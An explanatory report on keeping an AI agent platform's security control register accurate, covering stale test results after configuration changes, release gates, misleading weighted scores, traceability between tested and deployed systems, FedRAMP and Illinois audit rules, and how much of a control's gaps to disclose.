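The company's assurance case describes its October 2026 release, on which T1 passed its test. In November the company adds a reporting connector that lets an agent summarize a month of documents. The connector reads the retrieval index through a service account with access to every customer's documents, so the connector's own code has to select the right customer's. An error in that code could put customer B's prices in customer A's summary. The T1 test still passes every night because it covers only the routes that existed in October, so the register still lists T1 as "verified".

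T1's claim covers every route the platform offers, and the platform now has an additional route. Comparing the retrieval store with October's version would not expose the problem, since nobody has changed the store, its filter or its settings.

### What a result depends on

A test result describes the combination of parts on which the team obtained it. For T1, there might be 12: the retrieval store's code, its settings, the cache, the identity service, the harness, the tool gateway, the search tool's definition, the set of connectors, the model, the standing instructions, the customer API and the database supplier's software. Suppose each part has a 5 per cent chance of changing in any week, independently of the others. The chance that the tested combination is still running after w weeks is then:

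P = 0.95^(12w)

This gives 54 per cent after one week, 8.5 per cent after four, and 0.03 per cent after 13, when the next quarterly test would be due.

The 5 per cent figure is invented. Real parts tend to change together in a release, so more weeks pass without any change than the formula predicts. P is the probability that the old result still describes the platform in use, not the probability that T1 holds, because most changes leave the control working. If the company froze six of the parts, the four-week figure would rise to 0.95^24, or 29 per cent.

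The team therefore stores each result with the versions of the control's wording, code, settings, model, standing instructions, tool definitions and test. A hash is better than a version name wherever the company can compute one, because someone can change what a name refers to. For T1, the team also stores an automatically generated list of every tool and account that can read the index. The reporting connector's service account would have appeared there as a new entry, which would have reopened the row.

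Not every change affects every piece of evidence.

| Change | Evidence it voids | Evidence that still counts |
|---|---|---|
| A connector gains access to the retrieval index | T1's claim about every route | T1's results for the old routes |
| An engineer edits the store's filter | All of T1's results | Results for controls that don't use the store |
| A provider replaces the model | Measured failure rates of instructions, classifiers and review models | Scripted tests of fixed rules outside the model |
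| An operator rewrites the standing instructions | Tests of how often agents obey them | Scripted tests of fixed rules outside the model |
| An engineer adds an approved host | The review of what agents can do at approved hosts | Audits of earlier months against the list then in force |
| The company changes its approval policy | Verdicts on A1 under the old policy, for current use | The records of who approved what |
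| An engineer edits T1's test | The trial showing that the test detects a missing filter | Earlier results from the old test |

When a change invalidates a passing result, the row returns to "unverified" but keeps the old result with its date and versions. Claims about a past period don't expire, so records that supported A1 for September would still support it for that month a year later.

The company cannot hash a model that a provider hosts, so it may not notice when the provider replaces it. Results that depend on a hosted model therefore need an expiry date. If the provider made an unannounced change in 5 per cent of weeks, a four-week-old result would have a 19 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^4) of describing a model that had since changed. An expiry of two weeks would keep that chance just under 10 per cent.

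### Re-checking and the release gate

A release gate can read the register's results, but it must also check which still apply. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, built an engine that does this. They tried it on RepoAudit, a tool that uses a language model to look for bugs in code, to see whether a gate could still rely on the tool's findings.

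The engine stores each claim at the top of a tree, with control tests at the bottom. It also keeps a fingerprint of the current configuration, including the model, prompt and code repository. It counts a piece of evidence only after checking that it is intact, recent enough, and has the right scope, configuration and origin. It keeps evidence that fails these checks but leaves it out of the verdict.

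If the policy changes, the engine recomputes the verdict from the same evidence. If a new test run arrives, the engine adds it to the evidence and recomputes the verdict. If the configuration changes, the engine withdraws the old evidence and publishes "inconclusive" until evidence for the new configuration arrives.

The researchers ran RepoAudit 40 times with each of two OpenAI models. A stricter policy changed the verdict on unchanged evidence from "pass with exceptions" to "fail". Switching from one model to the other produced "inconclusive", as it should. Recomputing a verdict after a policy change took at most 1.1 milliseconds for one gate and 1.62 seconds for 1,000 gates, within the five-second limit the researchers had set beforehand.

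Those times cover only calculation on stored evidence, on one machine, and the 1,000 gates used copies of the same evidence. For T1, the engine could establish almost immediately that October's result no longer applies, but replacing that result would still require several hundred queries. The experiment does show that there is little reason for a register to keep displaying a stale "verified". But the engine can respond only to changes it can detect, and it cannot correct a faulty test.

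If no current verdict arrives within the gate's waiting limit, the engine publishes "inconclusive", and the organisation's policy determines whether the gate holds the change or lets it through under a recorded exception. For the reporting connector, the company should hold the release, because a leak between customers would do far more harm than a delay to the summary feature. For a rule about idle sessions, it might allow an exception, which needs an owner and an expiry date like any other acceptance. An urgent security repair is a harder decision, because holding it would leave a known vulnerability unfixed. The company could release the repair with the new connector switched off.

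A gate that blocks too many correct programs, as Sion and April's did, will not last long, because engineers will look for ways around it. Lupo and colleagues leave the effects of false holds and repeated exceptions on developers to future work. Meanwhile, the company can count how many holds found a real fault and how many exceptions it renewed.

Some changes also bypass the gate, such as an operator's edit to the standing instructions or a supplier's update to a connector. To catch them, the company runs tests on a schedule and compares the list of tools and accounts every hour. Either check can void a result between releases.

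### How an average can hide a failed control

Managers with hundreds of rows usually want a single score. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, describe how to calculate one from control tests. A test's score is the share of its checks that succeeded. Each control has a weight reflecting its importance, and the level above receives the weighted average:

s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights add up to 1

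The calculation repeats up the tree until it reaches the main claim. In their example, a score of at least 0.90 is green, a score from 0.80 to just under 0.90 is amber, and anything lower is red.

Suppose the company scores its nine verified controls at 1 and A1 at 0.

| Controls in the score | Calculation | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| All ten with equal weight | 9/10 = 0.90 | Green |
| A1 counts double | 9/11 = 0.82 | Amber |
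| A1 counts triple | 9/12 = 0.75 | Red |
| A1 counts triple, and the company adds four easy controls that pass | 13/16 = 0.81 | Amber |

With equal weights, the dashboard is green even though the mail connector can send email to people nobody approved. Raising A1's weight turns the dashboard red, but adding four trivial controls then turns it amber, even though A1 hasn't been repaired. E1 and L1 aren't included in the calculation because they have no test results to average.

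The framework creates an exception record when a control falls below its own threshold, so a manager who opened the tree would find A1's failure. The later engine also lets an organisation mark controls as mandatory. If a mandatory control fails, the whole claim fails regardless of the average, and if its evidence is missing, the claim is inconclusive. The company should mark T1, A1 and E1 as mandatory and show outsiders which controls it has marked.

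Thresholds for single controls can mislead too. The framework's example uses a threshold of 95 per cent, which suits a measure that varies from day to day. With that threshold, A1 would pass even if 100 of 2,000 emails had no approval.

### Matching the system tested to the system deployed

An outsider who receives a passing result also needs to know that it came from the system they are using. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) examines whether public records can show this. The study arose from a case in which a delivery pipeline (the automated steps that build, test and release software) approved an AI system based on 14 evidence records. The field that should have identified the tested system was empty in all 14, and none of the pipeline's own checks detected this.

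Azarang grades pipelines on a five-level scale.

| Level | What a release requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Approval by someone with authority |
| 2 | A passed automated check, with no link to the exact item checked |
| 3 | A passed check whose result carries a hash of the exact item |
| 4 | The same as level 3, plus an approval that refers to that hash |

Each pipeline receives one grade for what its configuration declares and another for what its published releases and records show. The second grade reaches level 3 only if the hash appears there. The difference between the grades is like that between a gateway rule and a refused connection.

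The sample was 30 public GitHub repositories. Fifteen documented using tools that produce attestations, which are signed statements about how a file was built. The other 15 were popular repositories with frequent releases. All 15 adopters declared level 3, but only because Azarang had selected them for using such tools. Five reached level 3 in their published records. Two reached level 2, because their released files had hashes but no attestation that Azarang could find. The remaining eight had no clear grade.

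Seven of those eight had only source code in their GitHub releases. Their built files were in public package registries, which the study did not examine. The attestations may be valid, but someone who reads the declaration on GitHub cannot check it there.

Five adopters therefore demonstrated the link they declared, which is 33 per cent of all 15 and 71 per cent of the seven whose releases Azarang could grade. The higher figure depends on a rule that Azarang added after grading, when an outside check showed that some low grades reflected missing files rather than broken links. The rule is sensible, and two separate gradings had already identified the same five successes. But seven is a very small sample. Even if it had been random, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 29 to 96 per cent.

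The two rounds of grading were also not fully independent, because Azarang, the sole author, used language models for both, although the second round had no access to the first round's grades. The rounds agreed on 19 of the 30 grades for published records. Their disagreements about adopters concerned lower grades and did not affect the five successes.

These successes concern ordinary software files. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, instructions, tools and retrieval settings, which can change while the files stay the same. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms, 20 for building and releasing software and 27 for hosting models or agents. None described recording a hash of this whole combination by default. Sixteen of the 27 hosting platforms gave most or all of it a fixed version number or name.

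A version number is useful, but it can stay the same while the system changes. On the hosting platform Vercel, for example, a team can edit routing rules to send requests to a different model without making a new deployment. Azarang also cites research on the largest public model registry, where 40.87 per cent of weight changes appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation. The survey covers what platforms documented in 2026, and Azarang plans to repeat it by February 2027 because the platforms are changing quickly.

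Until a platform provides such a record, the company has to make its own. It can compute one hash over the parts T1 depends on, store it with the test result, and have production report its current hash so a customer can compare the two. Some fields, such as the environment's name, legitimately differ between staging and production, so Azarang's method lists in advance which fields must match. Otherwise every comparison would fail. For a hosted model, the company can include only the provider's name and version, and it should tell the customer so.

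### What auditors can demand

The rules of FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, closely match the distinction between settings and enforcement. Its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires providers to supply evidence that a measure is in place and further evidence that it works. In its example, the provider first shows that firewall rules exist and then that the firewall blocks traffic. The guidance tells assessors to examine the measures themselves, including code where appropriate: "don't simply review documentation or screenshots."

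FedRAMP uses "verification" for checking that a measure is in place and "validation" for checking that it works. E1 could therefore pass FedRAMP's verification and still be "unverified" in the company's register. A buyer comparing the two documents should ask which meaning each one uses.

FedRAMP 20x is the programme's newer route to certification. *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists its security goals, which include automated testing of changes throughout deployment and regular review of whether machines are "appropriately configured" to limit network traffic. The network indicator alone might let a provider rely on configuration evidence, but the validation rule also requires proof that traffic is limited. Even then, a count of blocked connections would not reveal a route that bypasses the firewall.

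How often providers must check depends on their certification class, from A to D. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires 20x providers in Class B to verify and validate machine-based resources at least every seven days, and those in Class C at least every three. With the invented figures for T1, the tested combination would have a 54 per cent chance of surviving a seven-day interval and a 77 per cent chance of surviving a three-day one. For resources that are not machine-based, the limit is three months. Providers in Classes B to D also need an independent assessment every year.

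The same rules classify an out-of-date control statement as a vulnerability that the provider must find and repair, so T1's row in November would count as one whether or not the new connector leaks anything. The rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. They apply only to certified services and those seeking certification, so the example company would have to follow them if it wanted federal customers.

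There is little experience with 20x at this level. The pilot for moderate-impact services, which ended in March 2026, received 14 qualifying submissions, according to FedRAMP (2026). FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) also records a reduction from 60 indicators to 46, but ten of the 14 removed indicators became rules elsewhere and most of the others were merged. A provider's count of satisfied indicators is therefore hard to compare across the two versions.

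Illinois will require outside audits of the largest AI developers under Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to mandate such audits. Earlier laws in California and New York rely mainly on developers' own disclosures, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

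The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) states that the audit requirement applies to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

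An auditor's demands depend heavily on what the developer has written. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance, and update it every year. Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments, describes the audit as a check on compliance with that framework by someone with no financial interest in the developer. A developer that promises "appropriate network restrictions" will pass more easily than one that promises E1. The auditor could ask the developer to restate each promise as an auditable claim, but a vague promise may leave little to test.

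The example company trains no models, so the act does not require it to hire an auditor. Starting in 2028, it may still benefit if its model provider falls under the act, because it can read the published findings.

Two other measures give auditors less power. A public registry of AI auditors, the subject of California's AB 1405, can help a buyer find an auditor, but it does not by itself oblige a developer to open its records. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so an auditor could insist on access only under a contract or a law.

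### Publishing the gaps

A register that helps an auditor would also help an attacker. An attacker could learn from A1's row that changing the recipient after approval defeats the control, and which function is responsible. They could learn from K1's acceptance that every sandbox contains a key, and until what date the company expects to leave it there.

Keeping gaps secret protects customers only if attackers would otherwise struggle to find them, and it prevents customers from protecting themselves. Suppose an attacker would exploit a gap before its repair with probability q if the company kept quiet, and with probability r if it published the details. Customers who know about the gap can avoid a share m of the harm. Publishing reduces the expected harm if:

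r(1 − m) < q

Anyone who can control an agent might discover A1's fault by trying it. If q is 0.6 and r is 0.9, publishing helps when customers can avoid more than a third of the harm. They probably can, by switching off the mail connector until the company repairs it. Suppose K1's key is harder to find, so that q is 0.1 and r is still 0.9. Customers would then have to avoid more than 89 per cent of the harm for publishing to help, but they can do almost nothing about a key to the company's own software packages.

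These probabilities are invented, and the company also has options between silence and full publication. Telling only its customers about A1 gives them the same chance to act, while fewer strangers learn how to exploit it. For K1, the company can correct its website without describing where the key is or what it opens. A reasonable division might be as follows.

| Reader | Information |
|---|---|
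| The public | Corrected promises, the number of controls in each state, the age of the results, and how many entries the company has withheld |
| Customers, under a confidentiality agreement | Gaps that affect them, temporary protections and repair dates |
| An independent auditor | The whole register, including code locations, failing tests and signed acceptances |

This arrangement lets the company decide what is too sensitive to show, and the company has an incentive to hide embarrassing gaps along with dangerous ones. FedRAMP limits this discretion. Its *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) requires a provider to notify the programme within five business days if it refuses a federal agency access to certification data. Its *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) also allows the programme to make providers disclose details that would probably make an attack possible, when it needs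 them for a review, response or investigation. A private company could adopt a similar rule by letting its outside auditor see every withheld entry and report how many were withheld without good reason.

### Questions for a buyer or auditor

Most of these questions need an engineer's answer, preferably with the register open.

1. Who compared the register with the company's contracts and website, and which promises have no row?
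2. For an important control, which routes did the test try, and how did the team find them?
3. Which versions did the latest result come from, and do they match what is running today?
4. When did a change last return a row to "unverified"? If this has never happened on a platform that changes every week, the company probably isn't checking.
5. Who wrote the records behind a "verified" row, and could the team under audit have altered them?
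6. Which controls could fail without turning the overall score red?
7. How many releases passed the gate on an inconclusive result, and who signed each exception?
8. Which gaps has the company withheld, and has anyone outside it seen them?
9. Can the auditor choose a row and watch the company run its test in staging, first with the control switched on and then with it switched off?
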